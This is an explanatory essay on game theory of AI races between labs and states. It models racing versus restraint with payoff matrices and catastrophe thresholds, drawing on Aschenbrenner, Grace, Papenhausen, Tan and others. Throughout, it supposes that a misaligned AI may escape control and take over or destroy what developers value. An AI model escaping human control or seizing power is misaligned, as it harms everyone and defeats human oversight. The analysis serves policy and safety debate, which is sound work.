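# AI development as an arms race or a suicide race, and when racing is rational

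## The games that an AI race might be

In an AI race, companies or states compete to build more capable artificial intelligence before the others do. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, or superintelligence, which would go far beyond them. In the simplest version, two developers each choose whether to race, developing as fast as possible at the expense of safety, or to restrain, slowing down or stopping for the sake of safety. Unlike most contests, this one could end in catastrophe, meaning that an AI nobody controls takes over or destroys what both developers value. The probability of catastrophe is p.

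People who agree on that description still disagree about what a developer should do. Some think it must race because a rival will build advanced AI anyway, while others think racing is suicidal because the AI itself may win, rather than any developer. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can make this disagreement precise.

### Arms race or suicide race

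Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for racing in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, his series of essays on superintelligence. He begins with the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years over Iraq won the ground war in 100 hours. He thinks that with billions of automated scientists, a head start of one to three years could produce a similar military advantage, and a few months might be enough if AI speeds up its own development. The leader might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could respond. He also expects China to be a serious competitor, since it adds electricity capacity much faster than the United States and could steal American algorithms from poorly guarded labs.

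A safety treaty between the two governments therefore seems "fanciful" to Aschenbrenner, because a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see what it would lose by coming second. He contrasts AI with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which was stable because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have overpowered the other by secretly building more. An agreement to hold no warheads at all would be unstable. He thinks an AI treaty would be unstable too, because if a lead of a few months is decisive, a secret crash programme gives the treaty-breaker a huge edge.

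A neck-and-neck race alarms him, and he wants the United States to lead by two years rather than two months so that it can use part of that lead for safety, for instance by delaying six months at a critical point. The United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that China would lose. But much of this depends on the decisive military advantage, and not everybody believes in it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence, and other analysts who expect espionage to wipe out any lead. If they are right, a country would gain less by cheating on a treaty, so the treaty would be easier to keep.

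The opposing view is that an AI race is a "suicide race." This use of the term goes back at least to December 2022, when Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, applied it to one of three imaginary games in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. In that game, everyone loses everything as soon as anyone builds the AI. Grace meant it as a limiting case and added that few people are that pessimistic. She concluded only that nobody should take it for granted that AI is an arms race.

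Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, applied the phrase to the real race. In April 2023, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), he defended a proposed six-month pause on training the largest models against the objection that China would benefit. He wrote that the race is "probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it.'" He dropped the "probably" in November 2024, just after the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he wrote, "An AGI race is a suicide race." He argues that an AI better than people at general problem solving will also be better at AI research, and so able to improve and copy itself, that nobody has a reliable way to control such a system, and that a race leaves no time to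 find one. According to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI* (2024), he said on stage in Lisbon that year that whoever gets AGI first will lose control to it, and that he expected the US and Chinese governments to step in with safety standards.

Both descriptions are still in use. Niall Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, keeps the Cold War comparison but uses it to call for arms control. Rendall and colleagues count three dangers in a race. Falling behind the rival and stumbling into war are familiar from earlier arms races, but losing control to the AI is new.

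### Reading a payoff matrix

Suppose two labs, A and B, must each choose to race or hold back without knowing what the other will do. Each lab values winning at 10, losing at 0 and catastrophe at −15. Both think the chance of catastrophe is 0.2 if either races. If both hold back, nobody builds the AI, which each lab values at 3. These numbers are invented and measure only how strongly a lab prefers one outcome to another.

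Racing has an uncertain result, so a lab has to judge it by its expected payoff: the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, with the products added up. A lone racer, the lab that races while the other restrains, wins unless catastrophe strikes. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−15) = 5. The lone restrainer loses the race and runs the same risk, which gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−15) = −3. If both race, each has an even chance of winning provided that catastrophe does not strike, so each expects 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−15) = 1. A payoff matrix puts these results in a grid:

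| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −3, 5 |
| A races | 5, −3 | 1, 1 |

A picks the row and B picks the column. In each cell, A's payoff is on the left and B's is on the right.

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. Racing is then A's best response, the action with the highest expected payoff against a given action of the other player. If B races, A gets −3 by restraining and 1 by racing, so racing is again the best response. An action that is the best response to everything the other player might do is a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so racing is dominant for B too, and both labs end up in the bottom right cell with 1 each.

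That cell is a Nash equilibrium because neither lab gains by changing its own action alone. A lab that switched to restraint would drop from 1 to −3. The top left cell is better for both labs, but it is not an equilibrium because either lab could go from 3 to 5 by leaving it.

Racing in this example is individually rational, meaning that it is best for one player by its own values, given what it expects the other to do. It is still bad for the pair. A would much rather be in the top left cell than the bottom right, but A controls only the row, and the lower row gives A a higher payoff whichever column B picks. The two labs would need some way to choose a cell together. An individually rational player need not be selfish. A government that wanted the best for all humanity, and was sure that its own victory would bring it, could have the same payoffs as a greedy one.

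A gamble that makes sense for a player can still harm people outside the game, who would share in a catastrophe but get little of the prize. Grace pointed out in TIME in 2023 that it may not matter much to most of the public whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors pursuing fame and fortune may care a great deal.

### Four games

If the labs believe or want something different, the same arithmetic produces a different game. Here are one lab's payoffs under four sets of assumptions, with winning, losing and catastrophe still worth 10, 0 and −15:

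| Game | Assumptions | Both restrain | Lone racer | Both race | Lone restrainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | p = 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| Stag hunt | p = 0.4 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Harmony | p = 0.4 if one lab races, 0.7 if both do | 3 | 0 | −9 | −6 |
| Deadlock | p = 0.2, and mutual restraint is worth only 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | −3 |

The two labs above are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as racing alone, mutual restraint, a mutual race and restraint alone. An AI race is a prisoner's dilemma if each developer would break a pact even when it trusted the other to keep it, although both would prefer the pact to a race. From here on, "arms race" means a contest with these payoffs. Grace also models the classic arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, but a repeated one. The argument in Situational Awareness has the same structure. In its account,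 breaking out of a treaty brings dominance, staying in one that the rival breaks means falling behind for good, and a close race brings the world, including the side that edges ahead, to the brink of self-destruction.

In a stag hunt, each player ranks mutual restraint first and racing alone second. A mutual race still comes third and lone restraint last. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave and catch a hare. Some authors call the game a trust dilemma, an assurance game or a coordination game. An AI race fits if each developer would gladly hold back if its rival did too, but would rather take the risk of building AI itself than leave the rival to take it alone. There is no dominant strategy. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both Nash equilibria, and which one the players reach depends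 on what each expects the other to do.

Grace illustrates this game in TIME with a crowd standing on thin ice and riches on the far shore. One person considers sprinting because he trusts his own footwork more than Bob's, and Bob might go for it. Aschenbrenner runs together two motives, the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others will act on that incentive. In a stag hunt, fear is the only reason to race, and solid evidence that the rival is holding back would remove it. This is why verification matters so much to people who want a treaty. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence would not change a lab's choice, because the lab still gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Grace adds that if only the fear that China would keep racing stops the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down, and the United States would agree.

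In a harmony game, restraint is the best response whatever the other player does. An AI race is a harmony game if racing is so likely to end in catastrophe that a developer does better to stay out even while its rival races. From here on, "suicide race" means a race of this kind. In the example, a high p is not enough to produce a harmony game. If a second racer added no danger, joining the race would at least give a lab an even chance of winning, so the table assumes that two labs racing are more dangerous than one.

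Grace compares such a situation to eating sand, which people do very little of, without a treaty, because hardly anyone wants to. If AI were as bad for whoever built it, spreading good information might be most of the coordination the world needed. Tegmark's claim that the real race is suicidal is in tension with his statement that "No player can pause alone," which he makes about the AI companies and attributes to commercial and geopolitical pressure. In a harmony game, a player can pause alone and is better off for it. Either the companies do not share his view of the odds, or they want things that his argument leaves out.

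In deadlock, both players prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. Each ranks racing alone first, followed by a mutual race, mutual restraint, and lone restraint. An AI race fits this game if both developers think the danger is small enough, and delay bad enough, that they would reject a treaty of mutual restraint even if it bound the other side perfectly. Grace describes a motive that could produce this preference. People who expect advanced AI to bring very long lives may not want to be part of the last generation to die without it.

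An AI race could also be a game of chicken, in which each player does best to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. This would fit a race in which winning alone is well worth the risk, but a second racer adds so much danger that each developer would rather hold back than race too.

### What the players believe, and who they are

The numbers in a matrix represent what the players believe and want when they choose. If a developer thinks that p is 0.2 and the truth is 0.7, it will act on 0.2. Two players can also disagree about which game they are in. Suppose lab A thinks p is 0.2 and so believes it is in the prisoner's dilemma of the table, while lab B thinks p is 0.4 and believes it is in the stag hunt. Racing is dominant for A. B would restrain if A did, but if A races, B expects −3 from racing and −6 from restraint, so A's optimism is enough to draw B into a race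 that B regards as a disaster.

So the way people talk about the race affects how it unfolds. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, leaves out the possibility that the AI wins. Tegmark attributes the contest with China to each side's false hope that it could control what it builds. Beliefs about the rival's plans matter as much as beliefs about the technology. Rendall and colleagues do not think that China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, and they worry that an American sprint would provoke the very race it was meant to win. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* similarly argues that the perception of an arms race is likely to speed up development that is already risky. Grace has noticed that people in such discussions expect the enemy to believe whatever would make it race harder, even though a rival government has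 no reason to deceive itself about a machine that might kill its own citizens.

The two players may be countries or companies. In Situational Awareness they are an American-led alliance of democracies and China. Others have in mind two companies, or a careful lab and a reckless one. The choice affects the payoffs, since a company that comes second may lose its market, while a state may fear for its independence. It also affects the remedies, because a government can impose the same safety rule on two companies within its borders, but no authority can do the same to two governments. In practice the contests overlap, and company leaders use the language of the national one. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues report. A model of two companies may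 therefore need to include some of the states' fears in its payoffs.

A two-by-two matrix reduces all of this to four outcomes, and much of the argument is about what payoffs to assign them. Grace's article in TIME lists what one would have to know: how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one developer's safety work protects everyone else, whether coming second is a small loss or a major disaster, how much the danger rises when another party speeds up, and how the others would respond.

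## Katja Grace's three payoff matrices

Nobody knows the right payoffs for an AI race, so in her December 2022 essay Grace starts with very simple ones and changes them one at a time. She admits she made up the numbers. Two players each own ten units of stuff. Racing uses up one unit, and restraint uses up none. If neither player races, nothing changes and both get 0.

### Weapons, suicide and a coin toss

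In Grace's first game, the players race by building weapons, and a player that ends the round with more weapons takes everything the other has. If only one player races, it gains 10 units and spends 1, for a net gain of 9, while the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead and each has wasted 1 unit.

| Arms race | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| A races | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

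If B restrains, A gets 9 by racing and 0 by restraining. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −10 by restraining. Racing is dominant, although both players would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Grace remarks that "it's always better to get the hell out of this game." She thinks of the matrix as one round of a repeated game, and comparing the payoffs within a single round is valid only if A's choice doesn't affect what B does later.

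In the suicide race, each racer still loses one unit by racing, but there is no longer a prize to win. If either player races, both lose all ten units, and each racer loses its one unit as well.

| Suicide race | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −10, −11 |
| A races | −11, −10 | −11, −11 |

If B races, A loses ten units by holding back and eleven by racing. Restraint is the dominant strategy. Grace concludes that people who regard misaligned AI as near-certain death cannot cite other developers as a reason to race.

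Her third game, the "safety-or-suicide race", lies between these two. If anyone races, catastrophe destroys everything with probability p. Otherwise, a lone racer takes the other player's stuff, as in the arms race. Grace sets p at 50%, so a lone racer spends one unit for an equal chance of winning or losing ten, an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) − 1 = −1. The player who holds back loses ten units either way, to the racer if the racer's AI works and to the AI if it doesn't. If both race, neither takes anything from the other, but each still spends one unit and has a 50% chance of losing ten, an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−10) − 1 = −6.

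| Safety-or-suicide race, p = 50% | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A races | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, which makes the game a stag hunt. If B restrains, A gets 0 by restraining and −1 by racing. If B races, A gets −6 by racing and −10 by restraining.

### The thresholds at 45% and 90%

Grace says that the third game becomes the arms race if p is very low and the suicide race if p is very high. She does not work out the values of p where it changes, but they can be calculated from her payoffs. A lone racer expects 10(1 − p) − 10p − 1, or 9 − 20p. In a mutual race each player expects −1 − 10p, and a lone restrainer always gets −10.

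Suppose that B restrains. A gains by racing only if 9 − 20p is more than 0, which means that p is below 45%. If B races instead, A should join in only if −1 − 10p is more than −10, which means that p is below 90%. These two thresholds divide the game into three ranges:

| p | Lone racer | Both race | Lone restrainer | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | −3 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | Stag hunt |
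| 80% | −7 | −9 | −10 | Stag hunt |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | Suicide race |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below 45%, a stag hunt from 45% to 90%, and a suicide race above 90%.

In the middle range, a player's best choice depends on what its rival will do, which it rarely knows. With p at 50%, suppose A thinks there is a one in five chance that B will race. Restraint gives A an expected payoff of 0.2 × (−10) = −2, and racing gives 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × (−1) = −2 as well. So A must be more than 80% sure of B's restraint before holding back is the better choice, even though mutual restraint is the best outcome for both. That threshold falls to 50% if p is 60%, and to 12.5% if p is 80%. The more dangerous the technology, the less confidence a player needs in its rival's restraint before restraint is also its own best choice.

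Grace points out that mutual inaction is often an equilibrium in games like hers, even when the best response to a racing opponent is to race. She sees little sense in holding back if you know that your opponent misunderstands the game and is racing anyway. But if you can talk to your opponent, she thinks holding back looks like a good strategy in theory.

### A general formula

All of this depends on catastrophe being no worse than defeat, since a country loses ten units either way. A country would presumably rather lose an AI race than go extinct. Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, gave the two losses different values in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post mentions Claude Opus 5, so it dates from late July at the earliest. It credits Grace with making the basic point earlier.

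Papenhausen was answering Aschenbrenner and Hunter Ash, who had argued on Twitter that AI is nothing like nuclear weapons. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, and deterrence depends on this. Ash thinks that making an AGI and "firing" it are the same action, so a state that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if the other side secretly builds an AI and controls it. He concluded that the logic of deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%."

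Papenhausen replies that an AI race does closely resemble the standoff Ash describes, in which two nuclear-armed sides must decide whether to fire. Building nuclear weapons is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose building an arsenal lowers a state's payoff by 1 but lets it take 2 from an unarmed rival. A lone builder gets 1, its rival gets −2, and two builders get −1 each. Firing the weapons is a stag hunt if both sides can retaliate. In Papenhausen's example, a state that strikes first gets −2 because the other side hits back, so it would rather hold fire and get 0. But if it expects the other side to strike, it would rather strike too, because destroying some of the enemy's missiles raises its expected payoff from −5 to −4. Building a superintelligence is similar to firing, except that the danger to the side that goes first comes from its own AI rather than from enemy missiles.

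The model of the AI race has three ingredients. W is the gain from winning with an AI that the winner controls. The loser loses the same amount, W, to the winner. D is the size of the loss from catastrophe, which has probability p if either or both players race. Racing itself is free, both racers are equally likely to win, and nothing happens if nobody races. One player's payoffs are then:

| Outcome | Payoff |
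|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 |
| Lone racer | (1 − p)W − pD |
| Both race | −pD |
| Lone restrainer | −(1 − p)W − pD |

W disappears from the payoff for a mutual race because an even chance of winning W or losing W is worth nothing on average.

A player is tempted to break a pact if racing alone gives it more than 0, which happens when (1 − p)W > pD, or p < W/(W + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, so Ash's figure fits only this case. The threshold falls to 10% if D is 9 times W, and to 1% if D is 99 times W. Papenhausen thinks a ratio of 99 is plausible and calls 9 conservative, since catastrophe means that people lose control of the future and probably die out.

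The formula also works for the two labs whose payoffs were 10 for winning, −15 for catastrophe and 3 for mutual restraint. Gains and losses must be measured from mutual restraint, because a lab gives that up by racing alone. W is then 7 and D is 18, so the threshold is 7/25, or 28%. The labs were in a prisoner's dilemma at p = 0.2 because that is below the threshold, and in a stag hunt at p = 0.4 because that is above it.

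### Why losing badly does not matter

Ash's argument relies heavily on how terrible it would be to hold back while the other side wins. But the payoff from losing does not appear in the formula, because the threshold comes from comparing mutual restraint with racing alone, and the player does not lose to its rival in either case. Dreading a loss gives a player more reason to fear a rival's race without giving it more reason to race against a rival that is holding back. The odds of winning a mutual race are absent from the formula for the same reason.

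A commenter on the post objected that a victorious rival would probably not wipe the loser out, and that most of the loser's values might still survive. Papenhausen agreed but noted that this does not change the threshold. However, if p is very low and losing does less harm than winning does good, a mutual race is attractive in itself, and the players may prefer it to mutual restraint. A game with this preference is called deadlock. The two labs are in this position when p is below 10%. At p = 5%, for instance, a mutual race is worth 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × (−15) = 4 to each lab, and mutual restraint is worth 3.

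The worse a state expects losing to be, the more trust it needs to cooperate in a stag hunt. A government that thinks defeat means permanent subjugation will want much better evidence of its rival's restraint than one that expects to lose some exports. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) goes further than the model allows in calling mutual restraint "the rational choice for each state," because restraint in a stag hunt is rational only for a state that expects its rival to hold back too. Papenhausen claims only that an agreement is feasible as far as game theory goes, and sets aside the politics and personalities that could still prevent it.

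Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, begins with the opposite game. In his single-round model of the United States and China, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. He then adds an existential risk that accumulates over time, and finds that it could create the conditions for cooperation. Adding this risk matters because a model that leaves out catastrophe has D = 0, which makes W/(W + D) equal to 100%, so the model always favors racing.

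### What happened to the upper threshold

Grace's game has a range above 90% in which nobody races, while Papenhausen's has no such range below p = 1. The difference comes entirely from the payoff penalty for racing.

If B races, catastrophe is equally likely whether or not A joins in, so D cancels out of A's decision. Joining protects A from defeat if the AI stays under control. In Grace's numbers, this protection adds 10(1 − p) to A's expected payoff and racing subtracts 1, so the two balance at p = 90%. In Papenhausen's model, racing subtracts nothing, so A should race even if there is only a 1% chance that the protection will matter.

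In both models, the lower threshold is (W − c)/(W + D) and the upper threshold is 1 − c/W, where c is the amount racing subtracts from a player's payoff. Grace's values of W = 10, D = 10 and c = 1 give thresholds of 45% and 90%. If c is 0 instead, they become 50% and 100%.

Grace warns that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the research cost of building powerful AI. Raising D alone from 10 to 1,000 in her game moves the lower threshold from 45% to about 0.9% and leaves the upper threshold at 90%. A worse catastrophe therefore removes nearly all the incentive to start a race, but gives a player no more reason to stay out of one its rival has already started. The cost of development is also probably tiny compared with the fate of a country, so c/W should be much smaller than Grace's one tenth. If it were one in a thousand, a player would stay out of a rival's race only if p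 were at least 99.9%, so on these models a true suicide race requires a nearly certain catastrophe.

That conclusion, though, depends on Papenhausen's assumption that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or stop anyone from building one, so that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. In reply to another commenter, Papenhausen acknowledged that if the loser's AI might also escape and cause a catastrophe, restraint could become the dominant strategy throughout the upper part of p's range.

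The effect can be very large if each AI has its own independent probability p of escaping control and either escape means catastrophe. When the rival's AI stays under control, joining the race saves a player from an average loss of W, but adds a second AI that causes a loss of D with probability p. Joining is worthwhile only if W is greater than pD, so the upper threshold is now W/D. If D is 9 times W, racing stops being worthwhile at 10% against a rival that holds back and at about 11% against one that races. The game is a stag hunt only between those two thresholds, and above the higher one each player should stay out whatever the other does. If the loser's escaped AI caused catastrophe only half the time, the upper threshold would be about 22%.

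If two competing superintelligences are twice as dangerous as one, a developer may be better off letting its rival build one alone. This can be true at levels of risk that many researchers consider realistic.

### The size of the prize

Researchers' estimates of p are modest. Grace reported in her 2022 essay that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. In her own survey of more than 550 AI researchers, which she described in TIME, nearly half gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Papenhausen notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have named figures of 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI calls the probability "not zero" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls it "probably non-negligible".

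With Grace's payoffs, all these estimates except the very highest would put the developers in a prisoner's dilemma. If D is 9 times W, a p of 10% is on the threshold. If D is 99 times W, a p of 5% makes the race a stag hunt. Two people who agree about the probability of catastrophe can therefore disagree about which game they are in, because one of them values victory more. The surveys asked about AI in general, and a hurried race is presumably more dangerous than average, which would push p up.

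This is the weakest part of Papenhausen's case, and a commenter on the post attacked it. The commenter argued that catastrophe kills everyone alive, but victory could mean using the resources of a large part of the universe for whatever the winner thinks valuable. W could then be as large as D or much larger. A player's threshold is 50% if W equals D and 80% if W is four times D.

The commenter first dismissed this objection, arguing that real decision-makers do not do such calculations, but then found a more personal version of it. A superintelligence that arrives soon could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. An ageing chief executive might value an immensely long life at 100, the ordinary remainder of a life at 10, and death in the near future at 0. Compared with mutual restraint, this person gains 90 by winning and loses 10 in a catastrophe.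 The threshold is 90%, so the executive would race alone at any lower risk of catastrophe.

Papenhausen replied that most decision-makers, certainly those in government, are not thinking about life extension when they make choices about AI, although the heads of AI companies might well be. Papenhausen expected this to change, reasoning that immortality and extinction are both fairly obvious implications of taking superintelligence seriously, so a leader who comes to believe in one will soon believe in the other.

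The reply seems stronger for states than for companies. A president who raced for the sake of eternal life would have to persuade many officials and voters who have children and would rather not risk their children's lives. A founder who controls the board has fewer people to persuade. But the example of the ageing executive assumes that restraint means no superintelligence within that person's lifetime. If a pause lasted ten years and made the AI safer, a healthy fifty-year-old would give up rather little by waiting, and mutual restraint would be worth far more than 10. Relative to that higher payoff, W is smaller and D is larger, and both changes lower the threshold. The objection is therefore stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay.

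### When safety work helps the rival

A lab that gives up racing can put its researchers to work on safety, and some of what they discover may make the rival's AI safer too. A two-by-two matrix leaves this out, because a player that doesn't race simply stops. Grace built a spreadsheet to see how much difference the safety work makes.

Two players, Alice and Bob, each divide their effort between safety and capabilities. The more effort Alice puts into capabilities relative to Bob, the more likely she is to build AGI first. Each player's total safety is their own safety work plus a fraction of the other player's. The outcome depends on who wins, how safe the winner's AI is, and what the winner would do with it.

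Grace chose an example that sounds like a strong case for racing. Unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Bob is racing as fast as he can and does no safety work. Even if he wins with an aligned AI, there is a 5% chance of a somewhat bad future, while Alice would always get the best one. Alice has a 50% chance of beating Bob if she does no safety work and no chance if she does only safety work. Her safety work helps Bob half as much as it helps her.

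In the model, Alice should still put everything into safety, because getting Bob halfway to full safety is worth more to her than an even chance of winning with an unsafe AI.

A rough calculation, much simpler than the spreadsheet, shows how this can be true. Let the best future be worth 1 and everything else 0. If Alice wins with an unaligned AI, the result is worth 0.86 to her, since 14% of its outcomes are doom or mediocrity. Assume that a victory for Bob is worth 95% as much to her as her own, and that halfway to full safety means a 50% chance that his AI is aligned. If Alice races, she has an equal chance of getting 0.86 or 0.95 × 0.86, which averages about 0.84. If she works only on safety, Bob certainly wins, and she has an equal chance of getting 0.95 or 0.95 × 0.86, which averages about 0.88.

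In the same calculation, if Bob's victory were worth only 70% as much as Alice's, safety work would give her about 0.65 and racing about 0.73, so racing would be the better choice. The two options are equal at 86%. The choice in this example therefore depends mostly on how bad it would be for the rival to win with an AI that does what he wants. Aschenbrenner favors racing because he thinks a Chinese victory would be very bad, and the spreadsheet gives someone who agrees with him little reason to choose safety work instead. Grace thinks any humans with a vast intelligence at their disposal have a similar chance of creating something near a utopia. In the imaginary conversation before the spreadsheet, her opponent answers that the other side may be more foolish, may lock in a badly thought-out version of its values, and may not use the safety research at all.

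The last point matters because safety research helps a rival only if the rival adopts it. In Grace's example, Bob spends nothing on safety, so he would need to be willing to use Alice's methods despite never having funded any of his own. This is plausible if the methods are published and cheap, but much less plausible if they would slow him down, which he is trying to avoid.

Grace does not put much weight on the exact result. She thinks her models "probably aren't very good" but are still better than the intuitions that support racing, and she found that plausible changes in the parameters could make either going fast or going slow the better choice. A second version of the spreadsheet, in which players choose only their speed and safety work is fixed in advance, was similarly sensitive. Still, the example shows that a 7% chance of doom and a rival racing at full speed are not enough by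 themselves to make racing the selfish choice.

### The Trojan horse race

When Grace says that AI may not be an arms race, people tend to reply that the companies are obviously racing and say so themselves. Grace (2026) answers in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this confuses what people are doing with what is in their interests. If champions play chess as hard as they can but all the prizes are for checkers, they are not in a chess tournament and are making a mistake.

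Grace uses another image to keep the two ideas apart. Several cities are each trying to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do. A horse might be full of treasure or enemy soldiers. She asks whether knowing that other cities are pulling in their horses is enough to make you want the biggest one in your own town square.

The distinction matters because developers use the race to justify imposing very high risks on other people in order to win, and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down, on the assumption that rivals are immovably committed to racing. Both excuses require the incentives to be those of a race, not just that everyone is racing.

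But the image makes restraint look safer than it is in Grace's third matrix. A city that leaves its horse outside the walls is safe, at least for now, from the soldiers in its neighbour's horse, whereas anyone who holds back alone in an AI race loses ten units whether or not the neighbour can control its AI. With p at 50%, the answer to her question would be yes, because if the other cities are certain to pull in their horses, a city gets −6 by joining them and −10 by abstaining. Her complaint about giving up on rivals is harder to answer. In the same matrix, each city would leave its horse outside if it trusted the others to do so, and a city that never tries to find out whether they would gives up the best outcome available to it.

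## Why racing can be rational when takeover risk is high

A player can believe that catastrophe is more likely than not and still do best by racing. In Grace's third game, for example, when p is 80%, a player whose rival is racing expects −9 if it also races and −10 if it holds back. It would much prefer that nobody raced, but it can't bring that about by holding back alone.

### Racing against a rival who will not stop

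Suppose that lab B will race whatever lab A does. If A holds back, catastrophe strikes with probability p1, and otherwise B wins. If A also races, catastrophe strikes with probability p2, and otherwise A wins with probability q. Since B's decision rules out mutual restraint, let losing to B be the baseline, worth 0 to A. Let winning be worth W and catastrophe −D.

Restraint gives A an expected payoff of −p1 × D, and racing gives (1 − p2) × q × W − p2 × D. Racing is the better choice if

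(1 − p2) × q × W > (p2 − p1) × D

This condition only compares A's two expected payoffs and does not come from any published model. The left side is the value of A's chance to win, and the right side is the expected loss from the danger that A adds by racing.

Suppose p1 is 60%, p2 is 70%, q is 50% and W is 1. The left side is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15. If catastrophe is as far below defeat as victory is above it, D is 1 and the right side is 0.10, so A should race despite a 70% chance of catastrophe. If D is 2, the right side is 0.20 and A should hold back. A should race as long as D is below 1.5. If A's racing raised the risk by only one percentage point, from 60% to 61%, that threshold would be 19.5. If racing added no risk, A should race at any p below 1, as in Papenhausen's model.

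A adds no risk of catastrophe by racing if only the winner's AI can cause one and the two labs are equally careless. If each lab's AI has its own independent 50% chance of escaping control, p1 is 50% and p2 is 75%. With q and W as before, A should then race only if D is below 0.5, which means that, compared with winning, defeat would have to be more than two thirds as bad for A as catastrophe.

People disagree widely about how bad defeat would be. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. For anyone who believes the slogan literally, D is zero or less, and racing is the better choice however much danger it adds. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view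 when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would vaporize the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind, as *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) recounts.

### The suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan (2026) models a danger that no player can escape by holding back. He starts from real options theory, which studies when to make an investment that cannot be undone. The theory usually advises waiting longer if the project is uncertain and failure is expensive, but this assumes that a firm avoids the cost of failure by not investing.

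In the model, two players are developing an AGI worth V. The leader deploys it first, at a cost of I, and the other player becomes the follower. With probability p the AI turns out to be misaligned, and each player loses D. Otherwise the follower gets a share S of the value and the leader gets the rest. Tan works with the probability that the AI is safe, which is 1 − p. It increases with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. The payoffs are:

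| Player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Leader | (1 − p)(1 − S)V − pD − I |
| Follower | (1 − p)SV − pD |

The payoffs from leading and following both contain −pD, so the term cancels when a player compares them, just as D canceled in the decision to join a rival's race in Grace's and Papenhausen's games. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

A player would rather lead than follow once V exceeds the preemption threshold, I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − p)). A leader expects to gain by deploying only once V exceeds the survival threshold, (I + pD) / ((1 − S)(1 − p)). Only the survival threshold depends on D. When V is between the two thresholds, in what Tan calls the suicide region, a player deploys to avoid coming second, although it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed.

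The name "suicide region" is confusing because a player in that region gains by deploying before a rival who is about to deploy, while nobody gains by racing in a suicide race.

If the investment is 1, the chance of safety is 50%, a catastrophe means a loss of 10 and the follower gets no share, then the preemption threshold is 1/0.5 = 2 and the survival threshold is (1 + 5)/0.5 = 12.

| V | Leader | Follower | Neither deploys |
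|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.5 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | −3.5 | −5 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.5 | −5 | 0 |

At a value of 5, a player gets −3.5 from leading and −5 from following, so each would rather lead, although both would get 0 if they both waited. If the loss from a catastrophe increases from 10 to 100, the survival threshold rises from 12 to 102 but the preemption threshold stays at 2, so the suicide region grows without either player becoming slower to deploy.

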